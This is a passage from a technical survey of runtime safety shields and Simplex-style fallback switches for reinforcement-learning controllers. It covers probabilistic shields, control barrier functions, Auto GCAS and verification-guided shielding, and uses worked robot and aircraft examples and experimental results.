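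TempestPy, the tool that Pranger and Könighofer released in 2026, computes these risks with a model checker, a program that analyses every state of a model. It stores the risks, so users can change the threshold without repeating the computationally intensive part.

With h = 15 and the 5% threshold from the earlier example, suppose the robot slips by one extra cell on 10% of its moves. It is again 4 cells from the wall at speed 2. Braking has no risk. Staying at speed 2 has a risk of 1%, because the robot hits the wall only if it slips on this move and again while braking on the next. Accelerating makes a collision certain. The shield therefore permits the robot to brake or keep its speed, whereas the worst-case shield permitted only braking. With a threshold of 0.5%, this shield would also permit only braking.

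At 3 cells from the wall and speed 3, no action meets the threshold. Braking has a risk of 19% and every other action makes a collision certain, so TempestPy falls back on braking. The robot can reach this state without breaking the 5% rule. At 7 cells and speed 3, keeping its speed has a risk of 2.8%, so the shield permits it, but one time in ten a slip puts the robot 3 cells from the wall.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) compares each action with the safest one available instead of using a fixed limit. The shield permits an action if δ times its risk is no higher than the lowest risk in that state, where δ is a number from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes this test. But if some action has no risk, the rule blocks every action that has any, so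 at 4 cells and speed 2 it would permit only braking, however rarely the robot slipped.

Pranger and Könighofer tested TempestPy in two small grid worlds, with no limit on the horizon. In one, the learner has to reach a goal by crossing slippery tiles beside lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded learners earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded learner eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the other world, the learner has to avoid a patrolling opponent. Pranger and Könighofer modelled the opponent as an adversary, as in a safety game, and set the threshold to zero. The shielded learner soon reached the goal reliably, while the unshielded learner never learned to avoid the opponent. The shield's model matched both worlds exactly, so these results show what a shield can do under ideal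 conditions.

### A limit on each action does not limit the total

For example, a robot that carries parts between two rooms could take a long, safe route or cross a narrow plank, from which it falls 5% of the time. The risk formula assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible after the crossing, which here means taking the long route for ever. The plank's risk is therefore exactly 5% on every trip, so a shield with a 5% threshold always permits it. A robot that crosses 20 times falls with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Lowering the threshold to 1% doesn't solve the problem, because the shield would then permit a plank with a 1% risk, and about 100 crossings would bring the total to the same level.

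Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the requirement with high probability. They mention a stricter alternative that computes each action's risk assuming all later choices are as bad as possible. This would actually limit the probability of a violation, but it could leave some states with no permitted action and might restrict the learner too much.

A shield with a memory can do better by tracking the accumulated risk. If the robot's total probability of falling must not exceed 20%, the shield could permit four crossings, which carry a combined risk of 18.5%, and block the fifth, which would raise it to 22.6%. Heck and colleagues study shields of this kind, which guarantee that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays below a chosen bound.

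They prove that a shield cannot always keep every policy safe without interfering with policies that were already safe. The ordinary shield from a safety game does both when the bound is zero, but for any bound strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states in which no shield can.

The proof uses an example in which a coin toss sends the robot to one of two rooms. Each room has one action that certainly destroys the robot and one that certainly does not, and the probability of destruction must not exceed 50%. A policy that chooses the destructive action in only one room meets this bound, but a policy that chooses it in both rooms destroys the robot every time. When the robot is in the left room and requests the destructive action, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with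 a policy that meets the bound, but if it permits the action in both rooms, it lets through the policy that always destroys the robot.

Heck and colleagues then define shields that give up part of one goal. Their *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about what would have happened elsewhere, so it blocks the destructive action in both rooms. It always meets the bound, but in their experiments it permitted no more than an ordinary shield. Their *optimistic* shield assumes the best and permits the action in both rooms, so it can exceed the bound. A *saturated* shield meets the bound and cannot permit any further policy without breaking it. In this example, one saturated shield permits the destructive action only in the left room, and another only in the right. Saturated shields always exist, but somebody has to choose among them by deciding which permissions matter more.

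No known algorithm computes a saturated shield directly, so Heck and colleagues approach one step by step. They start with an ordinary shield and go through a log of the actions a policy requested and the history before each one. They permit a requested action after that history if the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow still meets the bound. The shield can also grow during operation, but only between runs. If it grew during a run, it would permit the destructive action in whichever room the robot entered, and the robot would always be destroyed.

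The table shows some of their results for policies that pursue rewards and ignore safety.

| Shield | Power management, bound 1%: total risk | Actions permitted | Drone delivery, bound 20%: total risk | Actions permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary shield from a safety game | 0% | 77% | 0% | 21% |
| Limit on each action | 47.9% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
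| Built from logs, with a guaranteed bound | 1.0% | 79% | 20.0% | 66% |

In these two tasks, the limit on each action had no effect. It worked better in a larger drone task with a bound of 20%, where it permitted 92% of actions at a total risk of 13.9%, while the guaranteed shield permitted 74%. A limit on each action can therefore work well, but engineers have to analyse the complete system to know whether it does. The guaranteed shields also brought little benefit to policies that acted at random.

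The guarantee added moderate overhead. In models with 15 to about 87,000 states, every shield answered at least 700 queries per second and used less than 500 megabytes of additional memory. However, the guarantee requires knowing all of the model's probabilities. It also applies to only one run from the starting state, so the risk still accumulates over repeated runs.

### Models too large to analyse at once

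The robot and the wall have 44 states, but five such robots together have 44⁵, or about 165 million. This growth is called *state explosion*, and it limits every method in this section. Pranger and Könighofer say that TempestPy still lists every state, which restricts it to small models.

Jansen and colleagues show that engineers can greatly reduce the size of a model. In the game Pac-Man, the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. A full model of one maze has roughly 10⁵⁰ states, mainly because each dot can be present or gone and so doubles the number of states. Dots do not affect whether a ghost catches the player, so they left the dots out, which reduced the model to about 10¹² states. They then looked only ten steps ahead, analysed each position separately and treated each ghost on its own. This left many small problems of about a million states each. They estimated how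 the ghosts behave by observing them in small mazes.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Games won in training without a shield | Games won in training with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 61 minutes | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the average score in all four mazes, but as the number of ghosts grew, it stopped helping the player win more games. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player. Calculating the risk from each ghost separately may also contribute. In a corridor with a ghost at each end, the player can escape from either ghost alone, so both calculations may give a low risk even though the player is trapped.

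Another way to save work is to analyse only the states that the machine reaches. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute the shield during operation, between one decision and the next. If a service robot takes ten seconds to drive down a corridor, there are ten seconds to compute which turns at the end are safe. Other robots move in the meantime, so the calculation has to cover every position they could occupy by then. The method needs no large table and still works if the building's layout changes. It was fast enough for a two-player version of the game Snake.

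But the calculation may not finish in time, so Könighofer and colleagues restrict the method to systems that can safely wait. A delivery robot can usually stop at a junction, but an aeroplane can't stop in flight. The method also suits machines that decide rarely. The robot driving at the wall decides at every step, which leaves almost no time for computation. The shield also checks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so the robot may end up in a place where every action is dangerous. To reduce this risk, Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the next decision.

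### Incomplete information and several machines

So far, the shield has always had the exact state. Suppose instead that the floor is dry and the distance sensor reports cells in pairs, such as "2 or 3". If the robot gets that reading while moving at speed 2, the shield must block it from keeping its speed, which is safe from 3 cells away but not from 2. After the robot brakes, it is 1 or 2 cells from the wall. If the next reading is again "2 or 3", the distance must be 2. The shield can therefore determine the exact distance by combining readings with its record of past actions.

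To do this, it plays the safety game on sets of possible states instead of single states. An action is acceptable only if it is safe from every state in the set. Having a safe action for each state is not enough, because one state might require a left turn and another a right turn. The 44 states have about 1.8 × 10¹³ non-empty subsets, too many to list. With this sensor and a known speed, only 64 can occur, because a reading never leaves more than two possible distances. A sensor that left the robot's position more uncertain would produce many more sets.

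The problem gets much worse when several machines cannot observe one another. Suppose two robots drive towards each other from opposite ends of a corridor. Together they have 44² = 1,936 states, and the number of possible subsets of those states has 583 digits. *Compositional* synthesis avoids the joint problem by computing a separate shield for each machine. Engineers can mark a line in the middle of the corridor and have each robot treat it as a wall. Each shield then has to cover only the original 44 states, and neither robot needs to know where the other is. The robots cannot collide as long as both shields work, but neither can use the other's half of the corridor, even when it is empty.

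Robots that share the same space need a more detailed agreement. If one robot follows another, the rear robot's shield might assume that the front robot never reduces its speed by more than one cell per step, and the front robot's shield would have to enforce that limit. This is called *assume-guarantee* reasoning. Pranger and Könighofer cite work by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling that applies it to shields for groups of learning machines. The rear robot's safety then depends on the assumption about the front one. If the front robot hits an obstacle and stops dead, the assumption fails, and the rear robot may run into it even though its own shield worked as designed.

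## Computing a safe set and a fallback for continuous motion

The robot on a grid had 44 states, so a computer could examine each one. A real robot's distance and speed vary continuously, which gives it infinitely many states. Engineers have to describe the safe set with a formula, a table of sampled states or a simulation, and they need a way to keep the robot inside it. Most machines are more complicated than the robot and the wall, where the safe set is d ≥ v²/2 and full braking is a fallback that works from every state in it.

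### Finding a safe set

If the equations of motion are simple enough, engineers can choose a fallback and solve the equations to find how close it brings the machine to the hazard. For example, a machine that brakes at 1 m/s² from speed v stops in v²/2 metres. Hobbs and colleagues do the same for a vehicle that can turn but not stop. If it moves at 1 m/s and its fallback is to turn left at one radian per second, it follows a circle with a radius of 1 m. It therefore needs 1 m of room when heading straight for a wall. When moving parallel to a wall, it needs 2 m if the wall is on its left, because the turn first takes it towards the wall, and no room if the wall is on its right.

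When the vehicle is 1.5 m from a wall on its left, it could still avoid the wall by turning right, but its fallback would hit the wall. The *recoverable region*, the set of states from which a particular fallback keeps the machine safe, is therefore smaller than the safe set. With a right turn as a second fallback, the vehicle would never need more than 1 m of clearance.

When the equations can't be solved, a *Lyapunov function* may help. This is a quantity, often similar to energy, that never rises under a given controller, so a state that starts below some level stays below it. Take a mass on a spring with a damper, whose position x and speed w must both stay between −1 and 1, and whose acceleration is −x − w. Hobbs and colleagues use the function V = 1.2x² + 0.2xw + 1.1w². Its rate of change is −0.2x² − 2w², which is never positive, so the ellipse of states with V ≤ 1 is invariant. The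 ellipse fits inside the allowed square, but it is smaller than it needs to be. For example, it excludes a mass at rest at x = −1, where V = 1.2, although the spring and damper would bring that mass back without it ever leaving the square.

A *barrier certificate*, a function h that is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary, has to satisfy a weaker condition: it only has to be non-decreasing in time at the boundary. By Nagumo's theorem, this condition is necessary and sufficient for invariance when the functions are sufficiently smooth. The robot's margin, d − v²/2, meets it under full braking. If the equations of motion are polynomial, a computer can search for Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates by *sum-of-squares optimisation*. It fixes the degree of the polynomial, then looks for coefficients that make each expression required to be non-negative a sum of squares. The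 search can fail even when a suitable function exists, for instance because the chosen degree is too low.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* approximates the largest safe set directly, without a fallback chosen in advance. It gives each state a value V, the smallest distance to the hazard that the machine will ever reach if its controller acts as well as possible. A state is safe if V is at least zero. For the robot moving towards the wall, V is again d − v²/2. For other machines, a computer lays a grid over the states, sets V to the present distance and repeats this update until the values settle:

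V(x) ← min( distance in x, max over u of V(state one step after x under command u) )

The update serves the same purpose as the elimination steps in a safety game. If wind or a slippery floor can disturb the motion, the computer also assumes the worst disturbance for each command. The drawback is that the grid must hold a value for every combination of the state variables.

Simulating the fallback during operation, as described earlier, avoids the grid. The simulated path must end in a *backup set*, where the machine can remain indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 50 kg spacecraft that must stay at least 0.5 km from another one in orbit and has at most 0.5 newtons of thrust. With its thrusters off and the right starting speed, it drifts around the other craft in a repeating ellipse. The ellipses that stay at least 0.5 km away form the backup set. Such a set may have no thickness,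 so even the slightest push moves the craft out of it. They therefore recommend a fallback that returns the machine to the set, or a thicker safe region around the original set.

The table compares how the work grows. It assumes 100 grid points per variable and a polynomial of degree four.

| System | State variables | Grid points | Polynomial coefficients | Numbers updated per simulation step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
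| Robot and wall | 2 | 10⁴ | 15 | 2 |
| Simple aircraft model | 6 | 10¹² | 210 | 6 |
| Detailed F-16 model | 16 | 10³² | 4,845 | 16 |
| Fifteen F-16s | 240 | 10⁴⁸⁰ | 144 million | 240 |

At eight bytes per value, the grid for the simple aircraft already takes 8 terabytes. The computation needed for simulation grows far more slowly because it follows one fallback from one state. However, the wrapper must repeat the simulation on every cycle, and this takes more computation if it must follow all the paths that an uncertain model allows.

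### A filter for the robot

The wrapper in the first example let every request through until the margin reached zero and then braked fully. A *control barrier function* makes the correction gradual. It lets the margin h shrink only in proportion to how much of it is left, so that dh/dt ≥ −αh, where the designer chooses the positive number α. For a requested acceleration u, this gives:

```
h = d − v²/2
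dh/dt = −v − vu = −v(1 + u)
−v(1 + u) ≥ −αh
u ≤ αh/v − 1        (for v > 0)
```

At 10 m from the wall and 4 m/s, the margin is 2 m, so the limit on u is α/2 − 1. This is −0.5 for α = 1, zero for α = 2 and +1 for α = 4. A small α makes the robot brake early and gently, while a large α lets it brake later and harder. After one second, the remaining margin is at least 0.74 m with α = 1 and at least 0.04 m with α = 4.

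For a machine with several commands and hazards, the filter solves a *quadratic program* on every cycle. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u lists the commands, and each hazard i has its own function hᵢ. The filter then finds the command that

- minimises ‖u − u_requested‖²
- subject to ∇hᵢ(x)·f(x) + ∇hᵢ(x)·g(x)u + α(hᵢ(x)) ≥ 0 for every i
- and to the limits of the actuators.

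The first two terms of each constraint add up to dhᵢ/dt, and α can be any increasing function that is zero at zero. For the robot, the constraint is −v − vu + αh ≥ 0. Computers solve such programs quickly because the constraints are linear in u.

The guarantee holds only if the program has a solution in every state of the safe set. For the robot, full braking is always a solution because it makes −v(1 + u) zero. But if the robot carries the boxes from the earlier example, which limit braking to 0.5 m/s², the old margin no longer guarantees a solution. At 9.9 m and 4 m/s with α = 1, the wall constraint is u ≤ −0.525, which is beyond that limit. The designer has to use the margin for gentle braking, d − v², instead. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a fallback ready in case the program has no solution.

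The distance itself would not work as h. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain u, so the constraint would not restrict the command. Higher-order barrier functions are designed for such cases and also constrain how quickly that rate changes.

If no formula for a large safe set is available, the filter can build its constraints from a simulated fallback. It requires every point on the simulated path to be clear of the hazard and the last point to be in the backup set. To determine how a current command would change that path, the filter must also compute how each variable at each later step depends on each current variable. This adds 4 numbers per simulation step for the robot, 256 for the F-16 model and 57,600 for fifteen F-16s.

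### Holding a command between updates

The derivation assumes that the filter corrects u continuously, but a digital controller computes a command and holds it until the next update. While the robot holds u, its margin shrinks by (1 + u) times the distance it travels. The table shows what happens if the robot starts at 10 m and 4 m/s and holds the filter's limit for 0.5 seconds.

| α | Command held | Distance afterwards | Speed afterwards | Distance needed to stop |
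|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 8.06 m | 3.75 m/s | 7.03 m |
| 2 | 0 | 8 m | 4 m/s | 8 m |
| 4 | +1 | 7.875 m | 4.5 m/s | 10.125 m |

With α = 4, the robot has left the safe set by the next update and will hit the wall at about 2.1 m/s, even though every command satisfied the filter's condition when the filter computed it.

α = 2 only just works here and fails elsewhere. At 1.5 m from the wall and 1 m/s, it permits full acceleration. Half a second later, the robot is 0.875 m from the wall, moving at 1.5 m/s, and needs 1.125 m to stop. No choice of α is safe everywhere. When the robot is standing still, the condition allows any command because the margin is not shrinking at that instant. If the robot starts 0.1 m from the wall and accelerates toward it at 1 m/s² for half a second, it would need 0.125 m of space, so it hits the wall.

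The remedy is to check the state at the end of the interval. If T is the time between updates, the filter requires

h − (1 + u)(vT + uT²/2) ≥ 0.

The second bracket is the distance travelled. The margin cannot grow while the robot moves forwards, so if it is positive at the end of the interval, it was positive throughout. At 10 m from the wall and 4 m/s, with T = 0.5, the largest safe command is zero. More frequent updates reduce the error of the continuous formula but do not remove it. With ten updates per second, the stationary robot is still at risk within a centimetre of the wall. Computing delay keeps the old command in force for longer.

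### The Simplex switch

The Simplex architecture applies the same check but can choose only between the learned controller's command and the fallback's. On each cycle, its decision module predicts the state the machine would reach by the next update under the learned controller's command. If that state is in the recoverable region, the module passes the command through. Otherwise the fallback takes over, so the machine always starts the next cycle in a state from which the fallback works. At 10 m and 4 m/s, a command of +1 fails the check and the robot brakes at −1, although coasting would have been safe.

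*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues) lists other ways to make this decision. If the model is uncertain, the module can compute every state the machine might reach within the cycle. It can also skip the prediction and shrink the recoverable region by the largest possible change in state over one cycle. For the robot at 4 m/s, the margin can shrink by up to 4.25 m in half a second, so the second method would make the robot brake at 10 m even if the learned controller only commanded it to coast.

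Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that a popular switching rule is unsafe. The rule simulates the learned controller and switches to the fallback only if the simulation breaks the safety requirement. In the robot's case, half a second of acceleration leaves it 7.875 m from the wall, so the rule would permit the request, but by then no fallback can keep it safe. A longer simulation does not fix this, because the simulated path can still end in a state from which no fallback can recover.

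The correct rule can also be too cautious. A learned controller might reliably turn right, away from a wall 1.5 m to the vehicle's left, but a switch that relies on the left-turning fallback would never let the vehicle get that close. Miller and colleagues try to reduce this unnecessary caution by training the switch itself. The switch earns a reward whenever the untrusted controller is in charge and receives a very large penalty for a violation. They prove that, with a large enough penalty, the best policy is safe whenever a safe policy exists. The trained switches were safe in every scenario they tested and often used the untrusted controller over 50% more than switches based on prediction. But training may not find the best policy, so a trained switch still needs its own verification.

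One worked example in Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial contains a misprint. Its two activation tests call the fallback when the margin is large, but they should call it when the margin is small, as the tutorial's algorithms do.

Hobbs and colleagues also compared switches and filters on a car that follows the same equations as the robot. The car started at rest 1.75 m from the wall, and its controller always requested full acceleration. The switch that simulated braking behaved almost identically to the one with a stored safe set, so computing the boundary in advance made little difference, at least for this system. The two filters also behaved similarly to each other, and stayed slightly further from the limit than the switches because of α.

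### Auto GCAS, a switch around a pilot

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The aircraft was in full afterburner when it began a steep descent from 17,000 feet, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Point of recovery*, and it fell below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, three times ordered the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

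The warnings and radio calls worked only if the pilot, who was the primary controller, acted on them. Auto GCAS works without the pilot's cooperation. It continually predicts the path its own recovery manoeuvre would follow and compares that path, plus a buffer, with stored terrain data. It starts the manoeuvre when the buffered path meets the terrain.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The saves are strong evidence that a simple switch can work in service, but they do not show how it would perform with a controller that requests dangerous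 manoeuvres far more often than a trained pilot does.

One fallback manoeuvre is enough for an F-16, but designs for less agile aircraft include three or more. A related system for avoiding other aircraft checks nine. With several fallbacks, the wrapper can wait until only one still works and then use it, so it interrupts the pilot as late as possible.

Handling several hazards is harder than handling several manoeuvres. If each hazard has its own monitor and fallback, engineers can verify them separately, but two fallbacks may need control at once. One design deals with the most urgent hazard first, as a pilot would. For example, the aircraft might climb to avoid a hill and leave its permitted airspace. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both hazards, but it takes much more time and money to develop.

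### Returning control and retraining

Early Simplex systems left the fallback in charge until a person re-enabled the other controller. To return control automatically without the back-and-forth switching described earlier, Phan and colleagues wait until another switch is unlikely to follow soon. They tested one rule on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, braking at 1.6 m/s² and 32 distance sensors. The rover must be able to stop 0.2 m from any obstacle. At top speed it needs another 0.2 m to brake, and a further 1 cm allows for obstacles that protrude between two sensor beams. At that speed, the fallback therefore takes over if the next step would bring any reading below 0.41 m. It brakes, turns to a random safe heading and drives on until every reading is at least 0.81 m. The rover needs five steps at full speed to cover the extra 0.4 m, so it cannot trigger another switch for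 at least the next four steps.

Their second rule simulates the neural controller from the current state and returns control to it if the simulated run does not trigger the fallback within a set time. They used this rule for an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. The system cannot remove insulin, so the fallback can only turn off the pump. A state is recoverable if the patient's blood glucose will not fall below 4 mmol/L with the pump off. Simulation accounts for the delayed effect of insulin more easily than a rule based on the current glucose level.

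While the fallback controls the machine, the neural controller keeps generating commands, but the machine does not execute them. A simulator computes where each command would have led, and a reinforcement-learning program retrains the neural controller, with a large penalty for any command that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region. The rover used its fallback in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the neural controller without its wrapper from 1,000 starting positions.

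| | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that left the recoverable region | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Runs that timed out | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Three million additional steps of ordinary training helped less than these updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations that the rover actually met. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the gain might be smaller in a new environment. The rover still needs its wrapper, since there were eight failures in 1,000 runs. The pancreas controller, which the researchers had deliberately undertrained, triggered the fallback in 250 of its first 400 simulated runs and in none of the next 9,600.

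The penalty matters because a network trained only on corrected commands has no examples of what to avoid. In another experiment, on a simulated inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks only on the corrected commands and others on their own unsafe commands with a penalty attached. When tested alone, the first group produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, usually within about 15 steps, while the second group never did in runs of 500 steps.

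### Checking a plan instead of proving the fallback

All these switches need a fallback that somebody has proved safe throughout a known region. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement by checking one complete plan at a time:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A planner, which can itself be faulty, adds further commands that are meant to bring the machine to safety.
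3. The decision module simulates the whole plan. It stores the plan if the machine stays safe throughout and would remain safe if it repeated the last command for ever. Otherwise it keeps the plan it already has.
4. The machine carries out the next command in the stored plan.

Suppose the robot is 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s and the learned controller outputs a command to coast for half a second. The planner adds eight half-second braking commands and a final zero. This plan stops the robot just as it touches the wall, so the module stores the plan and the robot coasts. If the learned controller then outputs +1, no plan that starts with this command can stop the robot in time, so the robot carries out the first stored braking command instead. It does the same if the planner crashes or the check takes too long.

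The safety proof is that a machine that starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with other safe plans always has a safe plan. The proof requires the motion model to be right and the decision module to accept only plans that are safe forever. Miller and colleagues mark the method's safety as conditional because checking only to the end of the simulated plan would not be enough. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the learned controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

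In one test, Mehmood and colleagues deliberately weakened both the controller and the planner, then had 12 simulated robots on a circle drive to the opposite side. The module rejected ten proposals, and the robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7. To be shown safe forever, a plan only had to end with the robots moving in straight lines that did not cross.

The second test used detailed F-16 models and a planner built from neural networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system described earlier. The networks were designed for two aircraft, and the researchers applied them to every pair in a group. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

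| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone caused much larger detours. With 15, the aircraft formed a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

Computing time may limit the method. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds. One laptop simulating 15 aircraft in turn could therefore cover only about seven seconds of flight for each aircraft per decision, so longer plans would need faster or parallel computation. Uncertainty is another difficulty, because a stored plan does not react to disturbances and the range of possible positions grows with each step. Computing that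 range took only about two milliseconds for seven of the ground robots, but their equations are linear.

### Extending and repairing a verified fallback

*Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for proving the fallback safe before deployment and enlarging its proven region during operation. Starting from a small set of states, the program computes boxes that contain every state the system could reach next under the fallback. Once each new box lies inside earlier ones, no further states can appear, so the proof covers all future time. But the boxes overestimate the reachable states, and these errors accumulate. The proven region can therefore be much smaller than the true one, in which case the switch calls the fallback unnecessarily.

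The wrapper can extend the safe set at runtime, only where the learned controller's requests lead. When a request would take the system outside the set, the wrapper tries to prove that the fallback can keep the system safe from the resulting state. If the proof succeeds, the wrapper adds that state and those that follow it to the set and allows the request. If the onboard computer is too slow, the fallback can take over while the proof runs in the background.

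The fallback may actually be unsafe in the new state. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) adds a repair step for this case. The step searches for a *patch*, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known region, and verifies the patch before adding it to the fallback.

In their small example, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8 and changes by 2 in each cycle. The fallback has a proven region from −1 to 2, and the other controller tries to push x as high as possible. When that controller first requests a move to 4, the program proves that the fallback can recover from there and extends the region. At 6 the proof fails, because the fallback has no rule for values that high and would let x rise past 8. The program finds the patch "down, down", which brings x back down through 4, and extends the region to 6. A second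 repair extends it to 8.

The method also handles requirements with deadlines. In a system of two water tanks, neither level may exceed 0.8 m, and if the second tank's level falls below 0.12 m, it must reach 0.3 m within 30 time units. When the main controller never added water, the switch activated the fallback at the last moment when the fallback could still meet the deadline.

A larger test used a simulated car on models of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. The car had to stay on the track and leave the kerb within two time units of touching it. The first proof took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. After that, an ordinary switching decision took about 10 milliseconds and a successful extension less than a second. Most extensions came in the first lap. Later laps still needed about 40 each because the car never repeated its path exactly.

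Each proof covers a box around the new state. Larger boxes mean fewer extensions of the proven region, but more of the proofs fail and the fallback intervenes more often. Over 7.5 laps, starting with no proven region, boxes of size 0.25 led to 2,945 extensions and 123 interventions, while boxes of size 1 led to 803 extensions and 268 interventions.

Repair was much slower, taking 4 hours for ten laps of Spielberg and 18 hours for ten laps of Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend running it in a simulator before deployment. The car model also made the problem easier, since the car could change speed instantly and the fallback could stop it on the spot. With realistic braking, every proof would have to account for stopping distance, which would enlarge the model and shrink the region from which the fallback can recover.

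## Using verification of the learned policy to decide where the shield acts

The wrappers described so far check every command, although most checks change nothing. If a check takes a lot of computation, engineers can save time by finding out in advance where the learned policy behaves safely. The *certified region* is the part of the input space where analysis has shown that the policy's own actions meet the safety property. The shield needs to run only outside this region.

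*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, which uses a verifier to decide where the shield can stay off.

### Splitting the input space

The method has five steps.

1. **Split.** Divide the policy's input space into boxes, and keep halving each box until it looks entirely safe, looks unsafe or is too small to halve again.
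2. **Verify.** Run Marabou, a verifier that either proves a property or finds a counterexample, on every box that looks safe. Any box with a counterexample joins the unsafe ones.
3. **Cluster.** Merge the unsafe boxes into fewer, larger ones.
4. **Encode.** Write the merged boxes as a logical formula and simplify it.
5. **Shield.** At each decision, look up whether the current input lies in an unsafe box, and run the shield only if it does.

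Suppose the robot's network issues an acceleration command every half-second and must always leave the robot enough room to stop. In the box of states with distances from 10 to 11 m and speeds from 3 to 4 m/s, the most dangerous corner is 10 m and 4 m/s, where the largest safe command is zero. If the verifier proves that the network never accelerates in the box, the whole box belongs to the certified region.

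If the network accelerates somewhere in the box, the program can split the box at 3.5 m/s. In the slower half, even full acceleration leaves the robot at least 8.125 m from the wall and moving at no more than 4 m/s. It needs at most 8 m to stop from that speed, so this half is safe whatever the network requests. The faster half stays uncertified unless further splits isolate the dangerous part.

The verified property must account for stopping distance, because a robot can be clear of a wall and already unable to stop before hitting it. Corsi and colleagues check only for immediate collisions, which suits their main test environment because its agent has no momentum. For a machine that cannot stop at once, the property has to be that each command keeps the machine in the safe set. The network's command does this inside the certified region and the shield's command does it everywhere else,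 so the next step always starts in the safe set.

In one environment, the first two steps left about 60,000 unsafe boxes, and searching them all at every time step could use up the time saved. Clustering shortens the list by merging boxes, but a merged box can also cover safe inputs. For the robot, the program might merge a box covering 10 to 11 m and 3.5 to 4 m/s with one covering 11 to 12 m and 3.8 to 4 m/s. The merged box would also include 11.5 m at 3.6 m/s, where every command is safe. The shield would run there unnecessarily and let the network's command through, which wastes time but doesn't reduce safety. Leaving an unsafe input outside the boxes would let a dangerous command through unchecked, so step 2 only moves boxes from safe to unsafe.

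### Finding safe boxes by sampling

For step 1, Corsi and colleagues use ε-ProVe, a program that Marzari, Corsi and colleagues designed for this kind of problem in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023). Listing every safe region exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, whereas an ordinary verifier has to find only one offending input. For one small network with two inputs, the exact method took almost four hours and found that 79.1% of the space was safe. ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds and returned 335 boxes that covered 78.5% of the space.

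The program gets this speed from random sampling. It draws n inputs from a box and runs the network on each. It marks the box as safe if all the outputs meet the property and as unsafe if they all violate it. Otherwise, it halves the box and tries again. A mixed box that has reached the minimum size does not count as safe.

If more than a share ρ of a box is unsafe, the chance that all n samples miss the unsafe part is less than (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With ρ = 0.5% and n = 3,500, this bound is about 1 in 40 million. Marzari and colleagues chose 3,500 samples so that the result would hold for up to 10,000 boxes at once with 99.9% confidence.

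Raising the confidence does not lower the permitted unsafe share, which stays at 0.5%. A box that passes may still contain a small pocket of dangerous inputs that the robot may visit often. Step 2 is meant to rule this out.

### What the method saved

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies for Particle World, a simulated arena in which an agent with four distance sensors has to reach a target without hitting anything. The five best succeeded in 91% to 97% of runs and had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier Marabou found unsafe inputs for all five.

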